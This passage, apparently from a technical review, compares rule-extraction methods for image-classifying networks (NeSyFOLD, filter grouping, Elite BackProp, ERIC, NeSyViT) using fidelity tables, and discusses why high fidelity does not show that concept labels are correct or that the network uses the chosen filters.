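| Five kinds of room | 0.67 | 0.68 | 131 | 83 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.23 | 0.33 | 78 | 184 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 418 | 320 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.90 | 271 | 216 |

Except on ten rooms, grouping made the rule sets 12 to 61 per cent smaller with almost no change in fidelity. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points. For desert roads, driveways and highways, the reduction from 60 to 53 conditions is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. The improvement is clearest for two rooms, where a person has to read 11 conditions instead of 28.

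The average fidelity for ten rooms is misleading because it includes the three runs that produced no rules, two with single filters and one with groups. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with counting these runs as zeros. Without them, fidelity is about 0.38 for single filters and 0.41 for groups, so most of the apparent advantage of groups comes from having one fewer failed run. Grouping also didn't shorten the rules, which averaged about 130 conditions with single filters and 230 with groups in the successful runs.

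Padalkar and colleagues had reported a much higher fidelity of 0.46 for single filters on the same ten rooms, using rules learned from only the 10 per cent of images in each class on which the network was most confident. The choice of training images for the rules can evidently affect fidelity more than grouping does. Even so, their rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the test images, and classified 42 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the network.

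The fidelity expected by chance depends on the number of classes. Random guessing would agree with the network about half the time with two equally common classes, but only a tenth of the time with ten. A fidelity of 0.68 on five room classes is therefore well above chance, but the rules still predict a different class from the network for about one image in three.

### Training the network to suit the rules

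Elite BackProp shortened the rules more than grouping did in most cases. Padalkar and colleagues took their trained networks, trained them for another 50 rounds with this method, and extracted rules from single filters again. They used five elite filters per class for most datasets and 20 for the two with the most classes. In the table, each entry gives fidelity and then the number of conditions:

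| Images | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0.89, 52 | 0.93, 28 | 0.93, 12 |
| Five rooms | 0.65, 171 | 0.67, 131 | 0.70, 30 |
| Ten rooms | 0.39, 208 | 0.46, 131 | 0.49, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.73, 626 | 0.75, 418 | 0.85, 99 |

The comparison with ERIC is slightly uncertain because its code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from earlier papers, though they used a similar set-up. The comparison between ordinary training and Elite BackProp is firmer, and the difference in size is large. For five rooms, Elite BackProp reduced 131 conditions to 30, while grouping reduced them only to 83.

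Grouping has the advantage of describing the original network. Elite BackProp produces a new network, whose rules are shorter partly because training gave each class fewer filters to depend on. The same is true of the class-specific sparse filters that Padalkar, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025. These two training methods therefore suit people who can choose which network to use.

Researchers have also extracted rules from vision transformers, which lack the filter maps that NeSyFOLD needs. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT, which replaces the transformer's last classification layer with a layer of "concept" neurons. Training encourages the layer to activate only a few neurons per image, push neuron values towards 0 or 1, and produce similar patterns for images of the same class. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the resulting zeros and ones. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom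 if it shows no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Like the crowd rule for streets, this rule makes sense only when there are few possible classes.

NeSyViT still labels its neurons with segmentation masks, using heatmaps to show where each neuron responds. But these maps may be less precise in transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a negative result for a different method, which breaks a transformer's internal representation into named concepts. The method reconstructed the representation with an accuracy of 0.98, but its concept maps were poorly localised, more like general heatmaps of the whole image than evidence for particular parts.

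### What fidelity says about the names

High fidelity shows that the chosen columns predict the network's answers, but not that their names are right. Renaming "bathtub" to "teapot" throughout a rule set would not change its fidelity, because the program reads only zeros and ones. Townsend and colleagues make the same point about ERIC, whose rules approximate the network whatever labels people give the filters.

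Ngan and colleagues extracted rules from a network that classified celebrities' faces as male or female, with a fidelity of 91.1 per cent. They named one filter after the shape of the brow because it responded around the right brow and eyelid. But a decision tree that used only annotations of make-up and accessories was 94.1 per cent accurate, compared with 93.0 for the network. Make-up was therefore a strong clue in these photographs. The filter might respond to make-up on the eyelid, but renaming it to reflect this would not change the rules' fidelity.

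Padalkar and colleagues checked the filters' labels directly. For each test image that the rules classified correctly, they looked at the region where each relevant filter responded and counted a success if at least one concept in the filter's label was visible there. Filters trained with Elite BackProp did better overall. Longer labels also did better, unsurprisingly, since a label with three concepts has three chances to succeed. Like concept share, this check can't show whether a label is too broad.

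Fidelity also doesn't prove that the network uses the columns. A rule learner can pick a column that predicts the answer only because it correlates with something the network does use. Sawant and Krejčí caution that such rules often approximate the boundary between a network's answers rather than the computation that produces them.

Muting can test this if the researcher applies it to the rules and the network together. Ngan and colleagues used both methods but did not combine them in this way:

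1. Choose images on which the rules and the network agree.
2. Mute one group's filters and record the network's new answers.
3. Recompute every column with those filters at zero, because overlapping groups lose part of their norm too, and apply the rules again.
4. Measure how often the rules and the network still agree.

Suppose a rule that requires the "bathtub" group classifies 200 images as bathrooms, with "bedroom" as the only other answer. After muting, the rules change their answer for 180 images, but the network changes its answer for only 40 of those. Agreement between the rules and the network drops from 100 to 30 per cent. The rules predicted the original answers well, but the network depended on this group much less than the rules implied. The network may also use another group, such as a toilet group, that the rule learner left out because one column was enough to predict the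 answers.

The same test can also check a group's name if it uses edited photographs. If a researcher erases a bathtub and fills the gap with plain wall, a group correctly named "bathtub" should become inactive. If the rules are also a good guide to what the network uses, the outputs of the rules and the network should then change on the same images.
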